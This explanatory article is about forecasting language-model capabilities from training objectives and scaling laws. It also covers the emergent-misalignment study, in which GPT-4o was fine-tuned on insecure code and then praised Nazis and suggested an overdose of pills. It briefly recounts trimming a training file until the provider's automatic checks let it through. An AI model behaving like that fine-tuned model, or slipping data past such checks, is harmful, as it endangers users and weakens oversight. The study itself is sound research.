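# Predicting which capabilities a training objective will produce before training

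## What is predicted and how predictions are scored

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers start with a network of random numbers and repeatedly adjust them so that the text that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The finished model can often write grammatically, do arithmetic and program, although nobody wrote these abilities into the network. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed". The discovery normally comes after the developer has paid for the training. Researchers have tried to predict what a large model will be able to do before it is trained, using the training objective, small models or past trends.

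### Tokens, loss and training

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. In next-token prediction, the model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. Here it is the loss, which is the average penalty over the tokens that actually came next. The penalty for each token is the logarithm of one over the probability the model gave it. If that probability was 0.25, the penalty is log₂(1/0.25), or 2 bits.

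If a model gives the three tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the penalties are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the loss on the phrase is 2 bits per token. Raising 2 to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is therefore the same thing as loss, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), treats them as the same in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Many developers use natural logarithms, which turn the 2 bits into 1.39 and change nothing else. Researchers usually measure loss on text held out of the training data, because a model can do well on text it was trained on by memorising it.

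Losses from different developers can rarely be compared directly. The LessWrong writer Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token without improving prediction. If the total loss on a sentence is 12 bits, the loss per token is 3 bits when the software splits the sentence into four tokens and 2 bits when it splits it into six. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes of text removes this difference, which is why the charts in Magic's blog post *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* use bits per byte.

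Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in large amounts of text. Post-training is everything after it. In a typical sequence, OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to increase a reward based on people's judgements of its answers (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). Reinforcement learning now also teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss does not depend on post-training, so it measures a model before much of its practical training has happened.

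Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A common estimate for pretraining is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, training a model with ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) relayed a statement from Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training.

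A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. HumanEval is scored by how many short Python functions a model writes correctly. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval and 86.4% on MMLU. Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, sampling and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out what a model can do. On GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, OpenAI's table lists GPT-4 at 92.0% with five worked examples and chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its steps. The table lists GPT-3.5 at 57.1% and labels that result only as using five examples, so part of the 35-point gap may come from prompting.

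### When an ability counts as untargeted

A capability is untargeted if developers did not choose the training objective or the data to produce it. GPT-4's result on a simulated bar exam nearly fits this definition. OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams it was tested on, but a minority of the questions appeared in the training data, so OpenAI reported the lower of the scores with and without those questions. GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers, compared with around the bottom tenth for GPT-3.5.

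Grade-school mathematics, which GSM-8K tests, was by contrast a targeted ability, because OpenAI included part of the benchmark's training questions in the pretraining mix. Targeting can also happen by accident. Portions of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, got into GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI dropped the benchmark from the reported results. Whether an ability is "untargeted" therefore depends on the training run, and an ability that is a surprise in one model can be a product goal in the next.

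Judging a forecasting method requires knowing whether developers trained their models on the test tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that such training can make later scores look more predictable. A method may therefore predict scores on these benchmarks well because developers targeted them, and it may do much worse on an ability that nobody targeted.

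### Four questions, from easier to harder

"What will the next model be able to do?" covers at least four questions, and success on one says little about the others.

1. What loss will the model reach? The quantity is an average over a great many tokens and moves smoothly as models grow.
2. What will it score on a named test? Here the forecaster has to get from an average over all text to one narrow set of tasks, and has to allow for post-training, which can shift scores a long way with no change in pretraining compute.
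3. When will the best models pass some threshold, say 90% on a given benchmark? CSET separates an economic part of this problem (how large a model will companies train next year?) from the scientific part of what a model of that size can do. Epoch AI's *capabilities index*, which puts many models on one scale, offers a simple approach: extend the past trend, and treat the result as a naive forecast.
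4. Which abilities will appear at all? For this there may be no test yet, and so no score to extrapolate.

OpenAI's own figures show the gap between the easiest and the hardest of these. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's current evaluation text. That fall of 0.08 accompanied a jump from the bottom to the top of the bar exam, but nobody could infer an improvement in law from the size of the fall alone. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once losses reach about 0.68 to 0.7, but says "I don't know what those capabilities will be" and allows that nobody may be testing for them today. AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), said that not one person on Earth had predicted which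 abilities would arrive at which loss. His claim, made in a social media post, is sweeping, but Pachocki concedes much the same about lower losses, and CSET makes the general point that people cannot predict capabilities they did not think to measure.

### Why the answer is wanted before the run

A training run as large as GPT-4's leaves no room for extensive trial and error at full size, so OpenAI wanted to use small runs to predict the results of the large one. It also argued that having a sense of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about safety and deployment. Several companies have since published safety frameworks that, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, name in advance the capabilities that would carry intolerable risk without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds make biological or chemical weapons.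 Tests can confirm such a capability only once the model exists, and good tests take a long time. CSET reports that it took almost a year from GPT-4's release to design and carry out trials of whether language models helped people plan biological attacks.

Governments face the same timing problem with less information. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In effect, this predicts capability from compute alone. Compute is a loose guide because better software lets developers reach the same capability with less of it. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the safety chapter in the accompanying code of practice doubted that the threshold would remain suitable for long. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a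 taskforce of companies that signed the code has discussed forecasting when models will reach risky levels of capability, and one idea was to pool the companies' estimates.

Some proposals would need forecasts even more. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean control over when developers build AI systems above a specified level of capability. A regulator enforcing such a limit cannot wait for test results, because by then the developer has already built the system.

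### Registered predictions, backtests and later fits

Forecasters register a prediction by recording it before the outcome could be known, so that they can't claim only afterwards that the result was foreseeable. The record specifies the test, the elicitation method, and the range of results that would count as correct. OpenAI, for example, registered its forecasts of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training finished.

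A forecast should be dated, because otherwise nobody can rule out that the forecaster had already seen the result. It should fix the elicitation method in advance, because otherwise a forecaster who predicted too high a score can search for a prompt that raises the measured score. It should also give a range, because almost any result is compatible with a forecast like "scores should improve substantially".

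*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, is a careful example of registering predictions. Before collecting data, the study recorded each registered prediction and the criteria for judging it in a file, then logged the file's timestamp and its hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the contents. The paper acknowledges that these records are local and that no outside registry holds a copy. It also separately labels the predictions computed after the experiments, which more papers should do.

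A stated range lets readers check how a failed prediction was graded. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), an experiment on six models, researchers committed in advance to a range for each of twelve small word tasks. They expected 0.45 to 0.60 on antonyms and observed 0.813. They included capitalising words as a task that should fail, expecting at most 0.05, but observed 0.473. They graded six of the twelve predictions as falsified and the other six as partly confirmed or near. Readers can dispute the lenient grades only because the published ranges show that all twelve observed values were above the predicted range. The models already existed, so these predictions were not forecasts made before training.

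A prediction's registration date is weaker evidence when the model has already been trained. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) registered predictions about when abilities appear during training, and tested some of them on public snapshots of models that other people had trained earlier. One prediction failed, and to its credit the paper reported it as registered. But the outcomes were already in public files when the researchers made the prediction, so readers have to trust that nobody had looked at them or picked up the answer from earlier papers. Predictions about a model that has not been trained yet avoid this problem.

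A backtest checks a forecasting method against past results. The researcher hides some of the results, fits the method to the rest, and compares its predictions with the hidden ones. For example, the researcher might fit the method to models released up to 2024 and predict the scores of models released in 2025. Backtests take little effort and can cover hundreds of cases, whereas registered predictions are few. However, the person designing the method usually knows roughly how 2025 turned out. Someone who tries twenty formulas and publishes the one with the smallest error on the hidden results has, in effect, fitted the method to those results too.

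When a curve is fitted after the fact, no data are held out to test it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the log-perplexities that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year before that point and by about 0.156 a year after it, some seven times faster. This is a useful description, but it isn't evidence that anyone could have predicted the bend, because the bend's position comes from the data on both sides of it. A forecaster who extended the older line for half a year from February would have expected loss to fall by 0.011, whereas the new line gives a fall of 0.078.

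### Scoring rules

The usual measure for numerical forecasts is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the misses regardless of direction. If a forecaster predicts scores of 40, 60 and 80% on three tests and the model gets 50, 55 and 83%, the misses are 10, 5 and 3 points and the mean absolute error is 6. Whether 6 is good depends on how well a simpler forecast would have done. If the previous model had scored 45, 52 and 80%, someone who predicted no change would have missed by less than 4 points on average, and the forecaster's method would have added nothing. The mean absolute error also hides bias, because misses of the same size give the same result whether the forecasts are all too high, all too low or a mix of both.

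Forecasts of an event, such as "a model will pass 90% by the end of next year", are given as probabilities, which a single outcome can rarely refute. Readers can check calibration over many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and if ranges meant to contain the true value 80% of the time do so. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If half of all questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

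The Brier score also rewards distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Always answering 50% earns 0.25. A forecast of 90% earns 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't. Ten such forecasts average 0.09 if nine of the events occur, but 0.41 if only five do, which is worse than always answering 50%. Exaggerating confidence also worsens the expected score. Someone who believes 70% can expect 0.21 by answering 70% and 0.30 by answering 100%.

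All these averages are less reliable than they look when the questions have correlated outcomes. Ten forecasts about ten benchmarks in one year may all depend on whether a single training method worked, and if it did, a cautious forecaster will be wrong on all ten for the same reason.

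## Reasoning from the training objective to the abilities it produces

A forecaster can predict a model's abilities by looking at the training objective and the training text and working out which abilities would lower the loss. This forecasting method takes the fewest resources, as it requires no small models or record of past scores.

Suppose a web page contains the words "351 times 373 is", followed by the answer, 130923. If a model can't multiply and spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits, its loss is log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, for each digit of the answer. The loss is almost zero for a model that can multiply. Training therefore favours learning to multiply, even if the developers never had arithmetic in mind. It also favours learning to translate, which helps predict pages that print a text in two languages, and learning grammar, which helps predict nearly all text. In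 a 2025 interview with the podcast AXRP, Owain Evans, who directs the AI safety non-profit TruthfulAI, said of fine-tuning data that a model predicts individual examples much better once it has learned the hidden structure in the data, and that training is generally good at finding such structure.

This is a strong argument that a good text predictor will have many abilities, but it is almost no use for forecasting which ones, because almost any ability helps to predict some text.

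### What the argument leaves open

A forecaster could try to rank abilities by how much each would reduce the loss, multiplying how often the relevant text occurs by the reduction each time. If one token in a million is a digit in a product like the one above, perfect multiplication lowers the average loss by about 3.3 millionths of a bit per token. The 0.08 gap in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is tens of thousands of times larger, so nobody could tell from it whether the model had learned to multiply. The ranking would also have to account for how hard each ability is for the network to learn, and the objective contains no information about that.

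A given loss does not determine which abilities a model has. One model might reach that loss with better arithmetic and another with a better memory for song lyrics. Formulas fitted to small models can predict the total loss, but not which abilities the model will use to reach it.

A model can also reduce its loss through shortcuts, without learning the general ability. For example, pages written for readers in several countries often print a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. A model could predict the Fahrenheit number by multiplying the Celsius one by 9/5 and adding 32, or it could memorise the common pairs. Both methods do equally well on those pairs. They differ on unusual numbers, which are rare in the text and so contribute little to the loss. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the objective alone whether training will produce a model that can apply linear functions or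 one that has only memorised common temperature pairs.

### *Embers of Autoregression*

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used this kind of reasoning to make predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-word prediction.) They drew on biology for their approach. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later, and they do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored food. Someone who knew only how the two birds feed could have predicted this difference. For a language model, the corresponding facts are its training task (next-word prediction), the text it trains on (from the internet) and its architecture (a neural network, which makes the model a statistical system).

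McCoy and colleagues used these facts to derive three hypotheses about accuracy on tasks with a single correct answer, where probability should not matter.

"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that models would do better on tasks that are common in internet text than on equally simple tasks that are rare, because networks generally improve with more examples.

"Embers of Autoregression" also predicts that models will do better when the correct answer is probable text. The argument uses Bayes' rule, which says that P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). In a cipher, only one decoding fits the input, so P(output), the general probability of that sentence, should not affect the answer. But a network estimates the fit imperfectly and gives some probability to decodings that are slightly wrong. Suppose it estimates P(input | output) as 0.6 for the correct but odd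 sentence and 0.1 for a wrong one that is 20 times more common in English. The products are then in the ratio 0.6 to 2, so the network favors the wrong sentence by more than three to one.

The last hypothesis was that the probability of the input would matter too, but less. A model has probably seen the enciphered form of "time" more often than that of "emit", so it should encode "time" more reliably. The effect should be smaller because familiarity with the input helps only on tasks where the model depends on experience with particular strings, whereas the model is somewhat uncertain about the answer on nearly every task.

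McCoy and colleagues' main test used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 100 enciphered sentences from a news site at each of the 25 possible shifts, stating the shift and showing one example. In a large public collection of web text, the most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13, the last of which is popular on internet forums for hiding spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly at a shift of 1, 76% at 3 and about half at 13, but under 3% at every other shift. It scored only 2% at a shift of 2, although a person who could undo shifts of 1 and 3 would have no trouble with 2. GPT-3.5 scored 21% at 13 and zero at every other shift.

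"Embers of Autoregression" varied the probability of the answer by replacing some words in the sentences with unlikely ones of the same length, then shuffling the result to make the sentences very improbable. GPT-4's accuracy at decoding a cipher with a shift of 13 fell from 51% on the original sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones. Its errors often made the text more ordinary, as when it changed the invented name "Annathon" to "Annabeth". Its accuracy at reversing a list of words fell from 97% to 53%. The probability of the input had a smaller effect, as expected. GPT-4 encoded 21% of probable sentences correctly and 11% of improbable ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

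Pairs of common and rare tasks gave similar results for GPT-4:

| Task | Common version | Rare version | Accuracy, common | Accuracy, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | shift of 13 | shift of 2 | about 50% | 2% |
| Encode a play language | Pig Latin | invented variant | 39% | 13% |
| Form an acronym | first letters | second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Apply a linear function | (9/5)x + 32 | (7/5)x + 31 | 33% | 0% |
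| Sort words | alphabetical | reverse alphabetical | 80% | 32% |

The linear functions are relevant to the worry about shortcuts because GPT-4 had some ability to convert temperatures, but none of it carried over to a function with slightly different numbers.

McCoy and colleagues used numbers to test an obvious rival explanation for the sorting result, that sorting backwards is simply harder. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions descending numerical order slightly more often than ascending. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well both ways, with 82% for ascending and 80% for descending. This is perhaps the most convincing result in the paper, because the hypothesis correctly implied that there would be no such difference for numbers.

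One result fits less well. GPT-4 did better at shifts of 1 and 3 than at 13, even though 13 was by far the most common shift in the web text. McCoy and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training data had a different mix of documents. They may be right, but outsiders can't check, and anyone who tried to use the method on a model with secret training data would have the same problem.

These predictions were not made before training, since both models already existed. They are also comparative. McCoy and colleagues say explicitly that they predict "X is harder than Y" for a language model, not that it can't do X, so they were content to use plain prompts instead of the ones that get the best results. The reasoning also gives the direction of a difference but not its size. Even knowing that a shift of 13 is about 60 times more common than a shift of 2, no one could have worked out that the scores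 would be 50% and 2% rather than 90% and 85%.

### The retest on a reasoning model

The 2023 analysis left out post-training, on the conjecture that pretraining shapes a model more because it is much longer. A year later, OpenAI's o1 made it possible to test this, since it had been trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in a long chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, ran a preview version of o1 on some of the earlier tasks.

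Most of the gaps between common and rare tasks closed with o1. It scored 99.9% on second-letter acronyms, where GPT-4 had scored 3%, and 100% on first-letter ones. Differences can be hard to detect when scores are that high, so McCoy and colleagues made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 again sorted better alphabetically than in reverse. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answers were ordinary sentences, but did worse at 12 when the answers were less probable. It also used far more thinking tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, despite nearly equal accuracy. The probability of the answer still had a large effect, with accuracy on the cipher ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

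McCoy and colleagues consider both the improvement and the remaining gaps consistent with their approach, since o1's training rewarded reasoning and probably also included a lot of next-word prediction. This explanation is reasonable, but the result is a weak test of their approach because they had allowed beforehand for o1 to be either less susceptible or still affected. A forecaster in 2023 who reasoned only from next-word prediction and expected second-letter acronyms to stay hard would have been wrong within about a year. o1 is now two years old, and these tasks may be too easy to reveal any gap in current models.

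### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is harder to predict from the training objective because it is a general ability to pick up tasks rather than a single task. Given a few solved examples in the prompt, the model handles a new case of the same kind without any change to its parameters. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), tested the model with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Across 42 benchmarks, scores with many examples rose faster with model size than scores with none. GPT-3 could also unscramble words and, after seeing an invented word defined once, use it in a sentence.

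GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt, although it was trained only to predict the next token. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) attributes this ability to the fact that documents are coherent over long stretches. To predict the later sentences of a biography, for example, a model has to infer from the earlier ones what kind of document it is reading, which Xie and colleagues call a latent concept. Given a prompt full of examples, the model infers what they have in common in the same way. In symbols, P(answer | prompt) is the sum over all concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt).

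Suppose a prompt lists countries with their capitals. Before the first example, the model assigns odds of 1 to 99 to the pattern "country, then capital". If each example is ten times as likely under that pattern as under the alternatives, three examples multiply the odds by 1,000, to about 10 to 1. After that, the model's predictions mostly follow the pattern.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial data set with this kind of coherence built in. Small models trained on it learned from examples in the prompt. They also showed some oddities of large models, including sensitivity to the order of the examples and cases where no examples worked better than a few. In-context learning improved with model size even when pretraining loss stayed the same. If that holds for large models too, even a perfect forecast of the loss would not predict some changes in ability.

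Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the cause of in-context learning in the statistics of the training data. A model can store facts about an item in its parameters or read them from the context. They found that reading from the context emerges when items come in bursts instead of being spread evenly, when there are many rare items, and more strongly when an item's meaning changes between contexts. Ordinary language has all of these properties. If a rare word appears five times on one page, it is easier for a model to look back up the page than to memorise the word. When a few items were very common and most were rare, as with words, a single model learned both to store facts in its parameters and to read them from the context.

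The two papers differ on which architectures develop in-context learning. Xie and colleagues found it in both transformers, the design behind GPT-3, and LSTMs, an older recurrent design that processes a sequence one step at a time. Chan and colleagues found it in transformers but not in recurrent models. Both results can be right because the papers used different data, but a forecaster who knew only the objective and the rough character of the text could not have predicted which networks would acquire the ability.

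Both papers explained in-context learning after GPT-3 had already shown it, so neither predicted it. Xie and colleagues call the ability surprising. Their argument doesn't depend on GPT-3, though, so someone could have made it earlier and registered a forecast. The explanations do give conditional predictions, such as that in-context learning will weaken if the training data lose their bursts and rare items. Researchers can test these on small models with little compute.

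Later work has made the Bayesian account more exact. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, describes a 2024 analysis that bounds the error for one idealised kind of model by log(N)/τ, where N is the number of component models in a mixture and τ is the context length, so doubling the context length halves the bound. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) notes that the earlier arguments concerned toy settings, and extends the account to large models in practical use. It describes the Bayesian view as a predictive framework, but it models a trained model's output given its context, which is different from forecasting a model's abilities before training.

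### Abilities nobody had listed

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), deals with abilities that, unlike in-context learning, no one had thought to look for. It argues that a large model's loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not, much as a seasonal average is easier to forecast than the weather on a given day. One example is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%. The training objective gives good reason to expect that models will eventually learn addition, but no reason to expect this between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

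Ganguli and colleagues then tested whether language models could predict if people who had been arrested would reoffend. Unlike addition, this was not already on the list of tests, and nobody would sensibly build a language model for it. They used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and prompts from an earlier study of human judges. Accuracy rose with model size, and their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63%. COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm made for the purpose, reached 66% on the same data. When the prompt mentioned race, the largest model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Ganguli and colleagues think nobody should use language models for this. They chose the case because the harm is flagrant, and they suspect that many other such skills exist undiscovered. The prompts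 contained a few worked examples, so the models may have learned part of the skill from them. That would make a model's abilities even harder to predict from its training objective, because they would also depend on which tasks users put in prompts.

The makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players discovered that with the right inputs they could still use it as a general model and get it to discuss any topic.

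How soon an ability is found depends on when somebody thinks of the right input. OpenAI's researchers thought to test GPT-3's arithmetic, so they reported it in the same paper as the model. Step-by-step reasoning took longer to find. A later revision of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) dates GPT-3 to 2020 and chain-of-thought prompting to 2022. It also reports that putting "Let's think step by step" before the answer lets large models reason with decent accuracy and no examples. Not all of those two years was delay in discovery, because other companies released several models as large as GPT-3 in the meantime, but anyone with access could have typed that prompt.

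Evans and his colleagues found another unlisted ability in fine-tuned models. As he told AXRP, they trained a model on pairs of numbers related by some function, one pair per example, so that no single example revealed the function. In some cases the model could then write the function as Python code. In a later project, a model fine-tuned to choose risky options described itself as a risk-taker, without any training in self-description. Reasoning from the objective explains why the first model would learn the function, since doing so lowers the loss on the pairs, but not why it could state the function, since no training example required it to. Evans says that language models "may or may not" be able to put into words the structure they have learned.

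### A surprise that researchers were asked about beforehand

Evans, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered "emergent misalignment" by accident during the self-description project and published the result in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. It sometimes listed leading Nazis when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, and sometimes suggested taking a lot of sleeping pills when a user said they were bored. It gave such answers about 6% of the time on a set of questions fixed in advance, and 20% of the time on a set chosen because the effect was strong there. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers on either set.

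Fine-tuning changed GPT-4o's disposition but did not give it a new capability. The model could already write villainous text, and fine-tuning changed how often it did so unprompted. "Emergent" does not have its usual meaning here, which is that a test score rises sharply as models grow. The case matters for forecasting because the researchers knew the training data and the objective exactly, and a survey recorded what people expected.

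Before publishing, the team showed researchers who did not know the outcome a long list of possible experimental results and asked them to judge how surprising each one was. The list mixed the real results with other plausible ones. In a description reproduced in *on emergent misalignment*, Evans says the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

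The design's strength is that nobody could claim afterwards to have known the result. The test was also easy, because respondents only had to recognise the right answer, whereas a forecaster working before the experiment would have had to think of it. But ratings of surprise aren't probabilities, so they can't be used to calculate a Brier score. Evans called it "a little survey" on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, and it is weak evidence about the field as a whole. He added that he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which describes follow-up experiments, treats the survey as a sign of "an alarming gap" in the understanding of alignment.

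After the paper came out, many people online said the result was obvious. Colin Fraser, who had made a relevant prediction beforehand, said he was still surprised. He had expected that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. He was correct, but he had not predicted how the model would change, so he would have been just as correct if it had become rude or religious.

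Betley's account, *finding emergent misalignment*, suggests the discovery might easily not have happened. OpenAI's automatic checks rejected the first training file, so he removed the most suspicious-looking examples until a version passed. With 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, the effect would have been so weak that the team would probably have missed it. He then asked the model how aligned it was with human values, though this wasn't the point of the experiment and he doesn't know why he asked.

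The explanation came afterwards and draws on the problem of shortcuts. Two changes would lower the loss on the insecure code. The model could learn to write bad code when someone asks for code, or the assistant's whole character could become more malicious, which would make bad code more likely along with much other bad behavior. The loss depends only on the code, so it hardly favors one change over the other. Evans guesses that the malicious character is easier to reach, because pretraining text contains many people who are bad in general and very few who write bad code but are otherwise kind and honest. Comparison experiments support this guess. Fine-tuning on the same requests with secure code produced almost no misalignment, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had asked for as teaching material. But Evans cannot explain why the rates are 6% and 20%.

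An explanation of this kind should predict further results, and to some extent it has. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that a team at Imperial College London got higher rates of misalignment by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Evans's group tested whether harmless data could also cause misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that together fit Hitler's biography, such as his taste in music, and the model took on his name and politics. Evans told 80,000 Hours that they had "played around with things a bit" to make it work, so the result shows that the effect is possible but not how often to expect it.

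Even with this explanation, the same group came across another result it had not expected. It fine-tuned models on about 200 examples to answer questions about birds using names that had gone out of use since the 19th century. Some of the models began to behave as if it were the 19th century, citing the electric telegraph as a recent invention and expressing the period's views about women. The researchers are still trying to understand why this happens in only some models.

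## Predicting the loss of a large model from small ones

Researchers can forecast a large model's loss with some precision, though the training objective gives little help in forecasting specific abilities. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the size they plan to build. The fitted formula, called a scaling law, relates loss to training compute, or to the number of parameters and training tokens.

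### The procedure, with an invented example

The forecaster trains several models with the same design and the same kind of data but different amounts of compute. The forecaster tunes each model by trying different hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose and training doesn't adjust. Two important ones are the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes between updates. A badly tuned model has a higher loss than a well-tuned model of the same size, which distorts the curve.

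The usual curve is a power law with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss, C is compute and b is negative. The floor c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It is above zero because a writer can often choose among several reasonable next words, and even a perfect predictor can't always predict which. The other term, aC^b, is the part of the loss that more compute can remove.

Suppose four small runs use 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP and reach losses of 4.00, 3.59, 3.26 and 3.00 bits per token. If C is compute in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP, the curve L = aCᵇ + c with a = 2, b = −0.1 and c = 2 passes through all four. The developer plans a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 times the compute of the largest small run. With that increase, the removable part of the loss, aCᵇ, halves from 1.00 to 0.50, so the predicted loss is 2.50.

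The predicted loss depends heavily on b. If the removable part shrinks with an exponent of −0.09 from the largest small run onwards, the big model will reach a loss of 2.54, and with −0.11 it will reach 2.47. A loss of 2.54 is 0.04 worse than predicted, and a run on the original curve would reach it with half the compute. That error of 0.01 in the exponent therefore raises the loss as much as halving the compute would.

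An error in the floor is harder to notice. A curve with a = 2.2, b = −0.0875 and c = 1.8 stays within about 0.01 of all four small runs, yet predicts 2.46 for the large one. If repeated runs of the same model vary by 0.01, the forecaster can't tell which curve is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, makes the same point about floors and exponents. It recommends fitting the law on smaller runs, checking it on a larger one, and looking for a pattern in the misses, since a curve that is too high in the middle and too low at both ends probably has the wrong shape.

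### Splitting compute between parameters and data

A developer can spend the same compute on a larger model or on more training tokens, and the loss will differ. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with both quantities:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the lowest possible loss, which should correspond to the unpredictability of natural text. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from using a network of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on a limited sample of text.

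Training compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling the parameters at fixed compute means halving the tokens. Loss is lowest when N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and D is proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both powers are 0.5, and 100 times more compute should go to ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. If α is smaller than β, the parameter term of the loss shrinks more slowly as parameters are added, and the best split puts more of the new compute into parameters.

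The loss is not very sensitive to how compute is split between parameters and tokens. Suppose α and β are both 0.3 and the developer moves from the best split to twice the parameters and half the tokens. The number of tokens per parameter falls to a quarter, but the removable loss rises by only about 2%. Researchers can therefore predict loss well and still recommend a poor split.

### Why two studies gave different advice

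Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, and that the compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. Their formulas let loss fall toward zero, although they noted that it must level off eventually. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They concluded that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as only C^0.27.

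Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that the optimal number of parameters and the optimal number of training tokens each grow as compute raised to a power close to 0.5. For a thousandfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 about 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the tokens, while the 2022 results of Hoffmann and colleagues imply about 32 times as many of each.

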